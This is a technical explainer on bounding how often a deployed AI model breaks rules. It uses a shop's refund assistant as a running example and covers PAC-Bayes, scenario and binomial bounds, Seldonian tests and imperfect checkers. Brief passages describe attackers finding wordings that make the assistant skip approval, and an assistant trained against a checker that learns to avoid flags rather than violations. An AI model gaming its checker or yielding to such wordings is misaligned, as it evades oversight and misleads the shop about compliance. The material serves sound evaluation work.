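No large network fits into 1.8 kilobytes, but the code can start from a pre-trained network, provided the shop's requests were not used to train it. The code then only has to describe the changes to that network. If the shop adds 1,000 weights at 8 bits each and changes nothing else, it needs about 555,000 examples for V ≤ 1%, regardless of the pre-trained network's size.

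PAC-Bayes bounds are similar but replace the number of bits with a distance between probability distributions. The shop chooses a distribution P over weights in advance and ends up with another, Q, centred on the trained weights. If models drawn from Q never break the rule on the training examples, then

V ≤ 1 − exp( −[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)] / N ),

where KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far Q is from P. Suppose both are bell curves with standard deviation σ in every weight, and P is centred on the pre-trained weights. The divergence is then the squared distance that training moved the weights, divided by 2σ². With 10,000 requests at 95% confidence, moving 10σ gives V ≤ 0.6%, and moving 100σ gives V ≤ 39%.

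This V applies to a model that draws new weights from Q for every request, so the model has to follow the rule even with noise of size σ added to all its weights. A larger σ improves the bound but makes the rule harder to follow.

Penalizing distance from the pre-trained weights can tighten a PAC-Bayes bound because it directly lowers the KL(Q‖P) term. An ordinary proximal update penalizes distance from the current weights instead, so many small steps can still take the model far from where it started. A developer who wants the bound should therefore limit the total distance from the pre-trained weights. These bounds are most useful when training makes a small change to an existing model, and much less useful for a large network trained from scratch.

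### The scenario approach

The scenario approach, from optimisation and control, gives a sharper bound for a narrower set of problems. It enforces a constraint on N randomly drawn cases and bounds how often the solution will break it on new ones. Suppose the shop freezes its network and trains only ten weights w that turn the network's internal features φ(x) into a refund amount w·φ(x). The rule is that the amount must not exceed a cap recorded with each request. Each training request then puts one linear constraint on w, so the whole problem is convex if the objective is.

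For a convex problem with d variables, the probability that V exceeds ε is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. This sum is the probability of fewer than d successes in N trials that each succeed with probability ε. By a standard bound on such sums (Chernoff's), it is at most exp(−(Nε − d)²/(2Nε)), which is no more than exp(d − Nε/2). Setting that to δ gives the usual rule of thumb:

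N ≥ (2/ε)( ln(1/δ) + d ).

For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,600 requests. Using the sum itself reduces the number to about 1,570, while the VC bound for no training violations requires 29,000. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) notes that the bound is the best possible for convex problems in general, because some reach it exactly.

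The theorem depends on how many cases influence the solution. A support constraint is one whose removal would change the solution, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) traces this limit to Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets. Because of this limit, a developer can calculate N before collecting any data.

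Training a network is a non-convex problem. According to *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), the proof uses convexity only to limit the number of support constraints, so the theorem still holds if a developer can show in advance that there are at most h of them. The theorem also requires non-degeneracy, which roughly means that the support constraints alone would give the same solution. *Two-stage Robust Energy Storage Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2021) points out that non-degeneracy is not assured for most non-convex problems, but that a later theorem does not require it.

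The later theorem counts after training. Find a subset of s training examples that would lead the same procedure to the same model. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

V ≤ 1 − ( δ / (N · C(N, s)) )^(1/(N−s)).

With 2,600 examples and s = 10, V is at most 2.8%, compared with 1% in the convex case. With 10,000 examples and s = 100, V is at most 5.6%. Since s is unknown until training finishes, the shop cannot use the formula to decide how much data to collect.

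Finding a small subset is also harder than in the convex case. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that an example can belong to the subset even if the final model is far from breaking the rule on it. Suppose assistant A has the lowest task loss but breaks the rule on one training request, so training selects assistant B, which declines that request. B complies with the rule there by a wide margin, but the request still belongs to the subset because training would have selected A without it.

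The greedy search in *Two-stage Robust Energy Storage Planning* solves one non-convex problem for every example, so a shop with 10,000 requests would have to retrain its model 10,000 times. For a neural network, the result would probably be useless anyway, because almost every example shifts the weights a little. That would make s close to N and the bound close to 100%.

### What the multipliers add

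All these bounds on V hold for any training method. The theorems about multipliers are mainly about how much worse the trained model's task loss is than that of the best compliant model.

A network can only approximate the ideal compliant function, and Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem for multipliers includes a cost for this. They call the result near-PACC learnability. The constraints hold to within ε as before, but the task loss can be higher by a further

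ε₀ = (1 + total of the multipliers) × Mν,

where ν is how closely the network can match any function in the ideal class, and M limits how fast the losses change with the output. With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that add up to 4, ε₀ is 0.05. More data does not reduce it, but a network that approximates better does. The theorem assumes that the losses are convex in the model's output, that the ideal class is convex, and that some network meets slightly tighter limits with room to spare.

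The compliance half of this theorem depends on a saddle point, which a non-convex problem may not have. A saddle point is a pair of a model and a multiplier in which neither can be improved alone. At such a point the model cannot break a constraint, because the multiplier could then raise the Lagrangian without limit. With the three assistants, the best multiplier is 2.5, where A and B tie. Neither model forms a saddle point with this multiplier, because A is over the limit, so the multiplier should rise, and B is under it, so the multiplier should fall. Training at the best multiplier may well return A, which has a V of 8%.

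Chamon and Ribeiro also analyse dual ascent, assuming that each step trains a model to within ρ of the lowest Lagrangian. They prove that the Lagrangian ends up close to the best compliant loss. This does not establish compliance either, since A and B both have a Lagrangian of 0.225. In their experiments, they alternated single passes over the data with multiplier updates, and they acknowledge that the theorem does not apply there.

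The experimental results were nevertheless good. On the Adult dataset, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Reversing the person's recorded gender changed a small unconstrained network's prediction for about 8% of test cases. With a pointwise limit on the change in the network's predicted probabilities, this fell to under 1%. The multipliers also indicated where the constraint was hardest to satisfy. The fifth of training examples with the largest multipliers contained a markedly higher share of people who were non-white, married or born outside the US.

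Boero and colleagues remove ε₀ in *AL-CoLe* by using the augmented Lagrangian, which closes the duality gap under the assumptions described earlier. If uniform convergence holds with error at most ζ for the objective and all m constraints, the task loss of the trained model differs from the best compliant value by at most

(2 + Λ)ζ + αmζ²,

where Λ is the larger of the multiplier totals for the true problem and the training problem, and α is the larger of the two quadratic weights. For one constraint with ζ = 0.01, Λ = 4 and α = 10, the difference is at most 0.061, and it shrinks to zero as the data grow. A large multiplier makes the bound looser because it means that a small error in measuring the constraint has a large effect on the best task loss.

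The theorem's bound on violations is again the basic bound. The solution of the training problem has a mean violation within the limit on the training data, so its true mean violation exceeds the limit by at most ζ. This bound applies to a violation term, not to V, so the developer still has to divide by a floor to bound V.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, deal with the tie between A and B in a different way. They bound how far the minimisers of the plain Lagrangian can exceed average constraints, and this covers every minimiser, not only a favourable one. Their result applies to the best multiplier that training visits, which is the one with the highest minimum of the Lagrangian. That minimum falls short of the best possible one by at most

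ηS²/2 + ρ,

where η is the step size and S limits the size of the violations. The bound on the excess also depends on the duality gap, so it is useful only for networks rich enough to make that gap small.

A large step size can make the guarantee very weak. In the one-parameter example with η = 5, training visits only the multipliers 0 and 2.5. The better of these is 0, whose model exceeds the limit by 0.5. In a fairness experiment, Elenter and colleagues found that the last model's constraint violations were always close to those of a random mixture of earlier models. The COMPAS experiment in *AL-CoLe* was less favourable to the plain method's last model, so a developer should compare the last model with the mixture before deploying it.

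### When the rule must hold on every input

The refund rules are pointwise, and a pointwise rule in effect puts a separate constraint on every possible request. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues give each training example z its own multiplier λ(z) and ask when the training problem has nearly the same optimal value as the true one. They show that the best multiplier is a ratio:

λ*(z) = sensitivity at z / probability density at z.

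The sensitivity limits how much the optimal value could improve if the rule were looser at z.

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 concerns a gift card, and gift-card refunds have a total sensitivity of 0.2. Their average multiplier is 0.2/0.001 = 200. If all other refunds together also have a sensitivity of 0.2, their average multiplier is about 0.2. Gift-card refunds matter as much to the optimum as all other refunds combined, but a sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no gift-card requests.

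If no multiplier exceeds γ, the optimal values of the true and training Lagrangian problems differ by at most

2ζ₀ + γζ,

where ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform-convergence errors for the task loss and the violation term. With γ = 200, even a ζ of 0.001 adds 0.2.

Without such a ceiling, the difference can shrink extremely slowly. Boero and colleagues give the example of minimising (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for every x that can occur, where x lies between 0 and 1. The true answer is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. Training uses only N values of x, so it sets θ to the smallest of them, x₁, which gives a loss of (1 − x₁)². This is too low by 2x₁ − x₁². If x is uniformly distributed, x₁ shrinks like 1/N. But if the probability of a value below x behaves like e^(−c/x) near zero, very small values are so rare that x₁ shrinks only like 1/log N.

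The violation rate in the same example behaves quite differently. The model breaks the rule only when a new x falls below x₁, and at 95% confidence the probability of this is at most about 3/N, whatever the distribution. The table gives both quantities, using e^(1 − 1/x) as the probability of a value below x in the last column:

| N | Bound on V | Error in loss, uniform x | Error in loss, small x very rare |
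|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.0006 | 0.21 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 0.000006 | 0.14 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 0.00000006 | 0.11 |

The negative result is about optimality. Using only uniform convergence, Boero and colleagues prove that a model that keeps the rule on every training example has a V of at most ζ for the violation indicator, and a task loss at most 2ζ₀ above the best compliant value. They cannot rule out a loss well below that value, which the model would achieve by breaking the rule on inputs too rare to appear in the sample. Chamon and Ribeiro's definition of learnability allows this, whereas the definition in *Everywhere Learning* requires the loss to be neither far above nor far below the compliant optimum.

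The difference matters only if a shop cares about the size of violations as well as V. In the last column, with 10,000 examples, the model can exceed the limit by 0.11 on the rarest inputs. In the gift-card case, an assistant trained on a sample without gift cards might pay all of those refunds without approval, which would add only 0.1 percentage points to V.

### Clipping the multipliers

Boero and colleagues suggest enforcing the ceiling by clipping any multiplier above γ to γ. They prove that the clipped problem is the dual of one that lets each example z break the rule by u(z), with a penalty of γ times the average violation. This penalty tends to concentrate the violations in a few examples and leave the rest at zero. In an illustration with noisy samples of a sine wave, a curve that had to pass close to every point was jagged. Clipping the multipliers at 1.3 let the curve miss a small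 fraction of the points, and it became smoother and closer to the true wave.

The relaxed problem is a familiar one. For a given model, the cheapest slip on each example is exactly the amount by which the model breaks the rule there, so the problem amounts to minimising

E[task loss] + γ E[ max(0, ℓ) ].

This applies a fixed penalty weight of γ to the clipped violation. The ceiling makes the optimum easier to estimate from a sample, with an error of at most 2ζ₀ + γζ, but that optimum is for a weaker rule. The trained model may then break the rule on some examples, making V̂ positive, and the developer has to add V̂ to ζ.

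### Which model complies

In a convex problem, solving for the multipliers gives the same model as solving the constrained problem directly. For neural networks, *Everywhere Learning* gives a full guarantee only for the direct solution, which keeps the rule on every training example by definition. For the multipliers, the paper claims that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian keeps the rule on every training example. Other minimisers may break it. For example, A breaks the rule at the multiplier of 2.5 while B keeps it, and nothing ensures that training returns B.

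Even the claim about one minimiser is doubtful when there are several training examples. The proof considers the average of several minimisers' violations and replaces negative values with zero. But the relevant theorem, Danskin's, uses the original values, and these can cancel. Take two requests and three assistants:

| Assistant | Task loss | ℓ on request 1 | ℓ on request 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1 | +1 | −1 |
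| G | 0.1 | −1 | +1 |
| H | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The best multipliers for the two requests are equal. F and G then both have a Lagrangian of 0.1, while H always has 0.3. So F and G are the only minimisers, and each breaks the rule on one request. This small class may not meet all the assumptions in the paper, but the disputed step uses no assumption that would exclude it.

A developer who checks the trained model on every training example doesn't need to know which minimiser training returned, because the bound V ≤ V̂ + ζ holds for any of them. For the task loss, Boero and colleagues suggest a similar check, which multiplies each example's unused room under the limit by that example's multiplier and averages the results. In the three-assistant example, B has 0.03 of unused room and a multiplier of 2.5, which gives 0.075, the difference between B's loss of 0.30 and the lower bound of 0.225.

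### Predicting whether coding agents will succeed

Boero and colleagues tested pointwise training on FLORA-Bench, a benchmark for predicting whether a team of language-model agents will solve a programming task. Each input pairs a task with a workflow, a graph of the agents' prompts and the order in which they pass on work. The tasks come from MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer training examples from HumanEval. The researchers trained three sets of networks, using ten random seeds for each. They trained the first to minimise the average loss, the second with a limit on the loss of every example, and the third with the same limit and multipliers clipped at 1.

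The multipliers were larger on the scarce HumanEval examples, as expected from the ratio of sensitivity to density. Under the unclipped method, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5, whereas training on the average loss left some with much higher losses. A loss of 1.5 means the network gave the correct answer a probability of 22%. A prediction is wrong whenever that probability is below one half (a loss above 0.69), so a cap of 1.5 still allows many errors.

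Compared with training on the average, the clipped method reduced the loss on HumanEval by 11.2% and raised accuracy by 10.0%. On MBPP the loss rose by 41.1%, mostly because the network became less confident about answers it still got right, and accuracy fell by only 0.7%. The evidence that these improvements carry over to new inputs comes from the test set, not from a calculated value of ζ.

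## Testing the finished model on fresh data

A developer can also bound V using only test inputs drawn after training ends. Bounds from training data are loose because the model depends on the same examples used to measure its violations. The model does not depend on the fresh test inputs, so a short calculation is enough to bound V. The bound holds whether training used a fixed penalty, a multiplier or proximal updates, and whether or not it converged.

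### Counting violations

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the assistant, including its weights, instructions, tools and any settings that control randomness.
2. Draw n requests independently from D, none of which influenced the assistant.
3. Run the assistant once on each request and count the violations, k.
4. Find the largest V at which a count of k or fewer would still have a probability of at least δ.

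The result is the exact binomial upper limit, or Clopper–Pearson limit. It is the V that solves

Σ C(n, i) Vⁱ (1 − V)^(n−i) = δ, summed from i = 0 to k.

With no violations, this reduces to (1 − V)ⁿ = δ, so V = 1 − δ^(1/n). Whatever the true violation rate is, the limit falls below it in at most 5% of tests when δ = 0.05. Here are some limits at 95% confidence:

| Test inputs | Violations | Upper limit on V |
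|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.77% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.23% |

The simpler margin used earlier gave about 1% for the counts in the last row. Using fresh data instead of training data makes a much larger difference. For a class with d = 1,000, showing that V is at most 1% took 2.8 million training examples without a violation, but it takes 299 fresh examples.

A compliant assistant can still fail the test. If its true V is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 requests without a violation, and even with a V of 0.1% the chance is 74%. A larger test can support the same 1% limit with some violations, such as one in 473 requests or two in 628. With 10,000 requests, the shop can accept up to 83 violations, and an assistant with a V of 0.5% would almost always pass.

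The shop has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it runs 299 requests, finds one violation, and extends the test to 473 in the hope of finding no more. An assistant with a V of 1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The confidence level falls from 95% to about 92%.

The requests must also be independent. If 30 customers sent about ten near-identical requests each, the 299 requests may amount to only 30 separate cases, and 30 clean cases give a limit of 9.5%. (All of these limits assume that the checker catches every violation.)

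### Choosing among several models

Suppose the shop trains 20 assistants with different penalty weights, runs them all on the same 299 requests and picks one that had no violations. If all 20 have a V just above 1% and their violations are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no violations. The usual correction is a union bound, which allows each assistant a failure probability of δ/20, or 0.25%. The chosen assistant must then handle 597 requests without a violation, about twice as many as before.

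*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of selection into a general method. The method initially assumes that each candidate's error rate is over the limit, then uses the test data to compute a p-value for each candidate. For violations, this can be the probability of seeing a count this low if V were exactly at the limit. Candidates pass if their p-values are below a threshold, which is set to keep the probability of passing even one candidate that is over the limit below δ.

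With confidence 1 − δ, every candidate that passes is therefore within the limit. The shop can choose whichever performs best on the task, even if it measures performance on the same test data. If no candidate passes, the method returns nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues mostly use the method to set thresholds on the output of a single trained model, but the argument works for any list of models the shop fixes before the test.

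The p-value formula can matter more than the number of candidates. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out the method with two options. The simpler one, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

p = exp( −2n(ε − V̂)² )

when the observed rate V̂ is below the limit ε. For a single candidate with no violations and ε = 1%, this needs 14,979 requests. The other option, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ when there are no violations, so 299 are enough.

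The shop can also avoid the correction for 20 candidates by testing them in a fixed order. A larger penalty weight usually means fewer violations, so the shop starts with the largest weight and works down, testing each assistant at the full 5% and stopping at the first failure. Suppose the eighth assistant is the first over the limit. Because testing stops at the first failure, the shop can wrongly pass an assistant only if the eighth passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%. So the shop needs 299 requests, however many assistants are on the list.

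The order can come from experience or separate data, but not from the test results. A poor order doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can prevent good assistants from being tested. If the assistant with the largest weight has one unlucky violation, testing stops with no assistant approved, even if the other 19 would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow several starting points that share δ equally. With four starting points, an assistant with no violations needs 437 requests to pass, still fewer than 597. They also describe a more flexible scheme that transfers a passing candidate's share of δ to others on the list.

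Testing for two rules needs no further correction if an assistant must pass both tests. An assistant that is over the limit on either rule has at most a 5% chance of passing that rule's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing both.

### Testing again after a failure

If the assistant breaks Rule A on four test requests, the shop may want to add those four to the training data and repeat the test. The retrained assistant will probably handle all four correctly, but finding no violations on the same requests is no longer good evidence of a low V. The same problem arises if a developer reads the failures and rewrites the assistant's instructions to prevent them.

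The developer can reuse the test set a limited number of times if they learn only whether each assistant passed. Suppose a colleague keeps the test set and reports only "pass" or "fail". The only information from the test data that can then influence a new assistant is that all the earlier ones failed. The shop can therefore treat up to 20 attempts as 20 candidates, and the same 597 requests are enough to test all of them.

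Testing each attempt on fresh requests lets the developer study every failure in detail, but the shop still has to account for the number of attempts. If ten assistants in a row are all over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. One solution is to allow an over-limit assistant a 2.5% chance of passing on the first attempt and halve that chance for each later attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first three attempts then need 368, 437 and 505 clean requests to pass.

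### Algorithms that can return no model

Some learning algorithms include the final test. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) call an algorithm Seldonian if the probability that it returns an unacceptable model is at most δ. Their algorithms split the data into two parts, using the first to select one candidate that is likely to perform well and pass the test, and the second to test it. They return the candidate if it passes and the message "no solution found" if it fails.

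*AI Safety*, an introduction by the research group at the University of Massachusetts, gives two reasons for this message. The constraint may be impossible to satisfy, or there may be too little data to reach the requested confidence. Either way, the shop needs a fallback, such as keeping its old assistant or having staff handle the refunds.

"No solution found" counts as a success under the guarantee, so the 95% applies to the whole procedure and not to the models that pass. Suppose every assistant the shop can train has a V of 1.1%. About 3.7% of them would get through 299 requests without a violation, which is within the permitted 5%, but every assistant that passed would be over the limit. Any test that a model can fail has this limitation.

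Some of these algorithms use approximations, such as Student's t-test, which relies on averages following a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms quasi-Seldonian. The approximation can be very poor when violations are rare. If an assistant has no violations in 50 requests, the observed variation is zero and a t-test gives an upper limit of 0% on the violation rate, but the exact limit is 5.8%.

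In the grade-prediction test described earlier, standard methods' mean errors for men and women differed by about 0.3 grade points, according to UMass. The Seldonian limit was 0.05. Thomas and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a student's average would be above 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. Their algorithms reliably met all five definitions, but needed a reasonable amount of data before they returned a classifier. Two existing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, always returned a classifier, but each method was unfair under at least one definition.

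Another experiment compared the safety test with a penalty by using each to improve a calculator that sets insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm penalized low blood sugar in its objective, but it often proposed settings that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which gives an exact binomial upper limit of 1.5% on its failure probability. It found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The two algorithms were otherwise very similar, so the difference probably came from the constraint and its test.

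However, the constraint only required that low blood sugar be no more common than under the existing settings. Under a similar constraint, the shop's new assistant could break Rule A on 3% of requests if the old one did too.

### Test data that also influence training

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, try to keep the test valid even though the test data affect training. In their system, a classifier labels possible actions as safe or unsafe, and a final step picks the best action whose estimated probability of breaking the rule is below a chosen threshold. To estimate this probability, the system counts the classifier's errors on "internal test data", a set of examples with known safety labels, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely an action labeled safe is to break the rule.

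These examples also contribute to the classifier's training, so its error rates on them can be misleadingly low. Conservative testing compensates by considering every output within a distance ξ of the classifier's output. An unsafe example counts as an error if any of those outputs would label it safe, and a safe example counts as correct only if all of them would.

For instance, suppose 2% of the actions that the refund assistant considers would break the rule, and the classifier labels 1% of unsafe examples and 95% of safe examples as safe. The estimated probability of a violation after a "safe" label is then about 0.02%. If conservative testing changes the two rates to 5% and 90%, the estimate rises to 0.11%. The 2% is the user's assumption. If the true figure were 10%, the conservative estimate would be 0.6%.

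Kim and colleagues prove that the true rates lie within the conservative ones if the space of inputs meets some mild conditions and ξ is large enough. The required ξ depends on how well the internal test data cover the inputs and on the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in the input. The theorem has no confidence level because it assumes good coverage, which the developer has to justify separately. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues set ξ to 100,000 divided by the number of internal test examples. This formula leaves out the Lipschitz constant, so it does not show that ξ was large enough.

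A second theorem concerns the amount of data. To keep both kinds of classification error below α, the expected number of internal test examples is at most

A α^(−m),

where A is a constant and m is the number of dimensions in the input. Kim and colleagues describe the data requirement as inversely proportional to the safety threshold, but the formula has that form only when m is 1. With ten dimensions, halving α multiplies the bound by about 1,000. In a fresh test, halving the limit on V only doubles the number of requests, whatever the number of dimensions.

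In one experiment, a system planned production for four products and had to stop making a product when demand for it fell too low. It earned more than three alternative methods, especially when violations had to be rare. Kim and colleagues set aside a quarter of their data as internal test data for the final evaluation, which avoided the reuse problem.

In another experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and it braked if no other action met the threshold. With 10 million internal test examples and strict thresholds, it averaged fewer than 0.00001 hazard entries per 1,000 steps, far fewer than robots trained with ordinary PPO or with PPO and a multiplier. Confirming that rate on fresh data would take about 300,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, all without a hazard entry. Kim and colleagues also report that more internal test data improved results for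 the robot and for a chatbot in a third experiment.

A developer can still freeze such a system and test it on fresh inputs. The test bounds V without assumptions about ξ, the Lipschitz constant or the share of unsafe actions.

### Rules that seldom apply

Suppose that only 0.1% of customers are distressed, instead of the 4% in the earlier example, and that people who read the transcripts can identify them. An assistant that never offers these customers a human agent has a V of 0.1%. It can therefore satisfy a guarantee that V is at most 0.1% while breaking Rule B every time the rule applies.

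The shop can instead bound the conditional rate by counting only the relevant cases. But 10,000 random requests would contain about ten distressed customers, and ten cases without a violation bound the conditional rate only at 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 such cases, or roughly 299,000 random requests.

Delplanque and colleagues also count violations only where a rule applies, and they leave the rate undefined if a model's predictions never produce such a case. Their counts are not suitable for a binomial limit, however, because the same family member can appear in many of a rule's cases, so the cases are not independent.

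Targeted sampling takes less work if the shop can find relevant cases without reading every request. For Rule A, it can search its records for refund requests above $500, although this would miss cases where the assistant pays $600 on a $400 request. For Rule B, it might use a filter that flags messages containing complaints or strong language. Suppose the filter flags 1% of all requests and catches 90% of those from distressed customers. About 9% of flagged requests are then relevant, so the shop needs to read only about 3,300 of them to find 299 cases.

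If those 299 cases are clean, the 1% limit applies to distressed customers whom the filter catches. The assistant might treat the others quite differently, for example because they describe their problem quietly. With 10% of distressed customers missing from the test, the conditional rate for all of them could be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

It is also hard to check how many distressed customers the filter misses. If the shop reads 10,000 unflagged requests and finds none from distressed customers, up to 0.03% of unflagged requests could still come from them. The filter finds distressed customers in 0.09% of all requests, so it could be missing up to a quarter of the requests they send. Combining these bounds also means dividing δ between them, which requires slightly larger samples.

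The shop could test the assistant on messages it writes itself, in the voice of distressed customers. This may reveal failures, but the resulting bound covers the population of invented messages. It applies to real customers' messages only if the two populations are similar enough.

### When the inputs change

The test bounds V for the distribution that supplied the test inputs. Let D′ be a later distribution, and suppose that no input is more than w times as likely under D′ as under D. Write r(x) for the ratio of the two probabilities, which is then at most w. The new violation rate is

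V′ = E[ r(x) I(x, f(x)) ] ≤ wV,

where the average is over the old distribution D. If V is at most 1% and w is 10, V′ is at most 10%. To guarantee 1% after such a change, the shop needs a limit of 0.1% beforehand, which takes 2,995 clean requests instead of 299.

The bound covers the worst case, in which the inputs that cause violations become w times as likely. Knowing what changed can give a much better bound. In the earlier example, 2% of requests led to large refunds, and the assistant paid at most 5% of those without approval, so V was at most 0.1%. If the shop starts selling furniture and large refunds become five times as common, V can rise to 0.5%. But the conditional rate is still at most 5%, provided the new large refunds resemble the old ones.

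If the shop knows r(x), it can reuse the old test data. It keeps each request with probability r(x)/w, which leaves a random sample from D′. With w = 10, it keeps about one request in ten, so a test of 2,990 requests leaves about 299 for the new distribution.

Usually nobody knows r(x), and the old data aren't enough to determine it. If the shop introduces gift cards after the test, requests about them had a probability of zero under D, so no finite w covers them. The shop then has to draw new requests and test again. Monthly tests would detect gradual changes, but for 95% confidence that all 12 limits reported over a year are correct, each test needs 546 clean requests instead of 299.

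Attackers fall outside this framework because they choose inputs that make the assistant break the rule. Suppose a certain wording gets the assistant to skip approval, and one ordinary request in a million contains it. An attacker who uses that wording every time makes it a million times as likely. Even if V is only 0.1%, wV is then 1,000, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Attackers can also find such wordings by trial and error. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success and can then repeat whatever worked.

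Attackers also choose their inputs after the assistant is frozen, based on how it behaves. The binomial limit requires inputs that do not depend on the model in this way. The shop can hire people to attack the assistant and measure how often they succeed, but the result applies only to attackers who use similar methods. For Rule A, the payment gate described earlier offers stronger protection, because it works however the customer words the request.

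## When the checker of the rule makes mistakes

A binomial limit from fresh test data is only as reliable as the checker that counts the violations. The program that checks Rule A makes few mistakes, but the check for Rule B depends on the distress classifier. That check flags every transcript in which the classifier found distress and the assistant offered no human agent. The shop can measure the flagged rate q on as many transcripts as it likes, but the rule is about V.

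### From the flagged rate to the violation rate

The checker's sensitivity s is the share of true violations that it flags. Its specificity c is the share of compliant outputs that it passes, so 1 − c is its false-alarm rate. Flags come from both true violations and false alarms:

q = sV + (1 − c)(1 − V).

Solving for V gives the corrected violation rate:

V = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. With q = 2%, s = 0.80 and c = 0.99, V is about 1.3%. In 10,000 requests, that means about 127 violations. The checker flags about 101 of them, misses about 25, and raises about 99 false alarms. The correction requires s + c to be above 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the checker flags violations and compliant outputs at the same rate, so q provides no information about V.

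When violations are rare, a small error in c matters much more than one in s. If s were 0.70 instead of 0.80, V would rise only from 1.3% to 1.4%. But if c were 0.995 instead of 0.99, V would be 1.9%, and if c were 0.98, V would be zero. An error in the false-alarm rate, 1 − c, has (1 − V)/V times the effect of an equal error in s, or about 78 times at a V of 1.3%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives this ratio for a related estimator, and it also holds here.

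### Training against the checker

If the shop also uses this checker in training, the assistant learns to avoid flags, which is easier than avoiding violations. Suppose it starts with 300 violations in 10,000 requests, of which the checker flags 240 and misses 60. Training eliminates 200 of the flagged violations and none of the others. V falls from 3% to 1%, but the checker now flags only 40 of the 100 remaining violations, so s falls from 0.80 to 0.40. A shop that still used the old s would estimate V at 0.5%, half the true rate. In the earlier example, with s at 0.40, a flagged rate of 2% would mean a V of 2.6% instead of 1.3%.

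Training changes specificity too. The assistant may learn to offer a human agent to everyone the classifier labels as distressed, including calm customers it has mislabelled, which removes the false alarms. If training removes every flag, the checker misses every remaining violation, so s = 0 and c = 1, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero. The old values of s and c would give a V of −1.3%, which would at least alert the shop to the problem. Until then, the old values give a corrected rate that is wrong but looks plausible.

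Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a checker's error rates can differ between the models it grades. The checkers were language models that judged the reasoning behind other models' answers to multiple-choice questions, so the correct grades were known. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of the correct answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 74.6% of those from another, Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler corrected Gemma's score with error rates measured on Qwen's answers, its estimated accuracy was 24.4%, but its true accuracy was 76.6%. The corrected scores put Qwen ahead by 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49, although Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8.

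Fiedler compared two different models, so the experiment doesn't show how much training against a judge changes the judge's error rates. The tests by Pandit and colleagues, described earlier, are closer to measuring this. Their counts imply that the cost model caught at most 65% of the unsafe responses from the language model trained against it, even if all its flags were correct. Another version of the cost model caught 98.5% of the unsafe responses in a standard test set. Training against a checker is expected to cause such a drop, but the two versions had different training data and the tests used different prompts, which may explain part of it.

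The shop therefore has to measure s and c on outputs of the final model, and again if it retrains. Fiedler recommends reporting s + c − 1 for each model, with an interval for the difference between models. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against reusing error rates, but reuse can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On maths questions the interval included zero, yet reusing Qwen's error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

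### What uncertainty in s and c costs

Suppose people label outputs of the final assistant and confirm 100 violations and 1,000 compliant outputs. The checker flagged 80 of the violations and 10 of the compliant outputs. It also flags 2,000 of 100,000 fresh requests. These counts give the same s, c and q as before, but all three are now estimates.

For an upper limit on V, the shop combines an upper limit on q, a lower limit on s and an upper limit on c. (A checker with fewer false alarms leaves more flags that must be true violations.) All three limits have to hold at once, so they share δ. With δ = 5%, the shop could allow 2% each for s and c, and 1% for q, which is cheap to measure precisely. The exact binomial limits are then about 0.70 for s, 0.995 for c and 2.1% for q. The table shows how much each source of uncertainty adds, using the same shares of δ throughout:

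| What the shop has to estimate | Upper limit on V |
|---|---|
| q only | 1.40% |
| q and s | 1.59% |
| q and c | 2.07% |
| q, s and c | 2.35% |

Most of the increase comes from estimating c. Moving some of δ from s to c hardly changes the limit, but labeling more outputs lowers it. With 10,000 labeled compliant outputs and 100 false alarms, the limit falls from 2.35% to about 1.9%. The shop can also avoid estimating c by assuming there are no false alarms, which gives V ≤ q/s. This limit is always valid, but here it would be about 3%.

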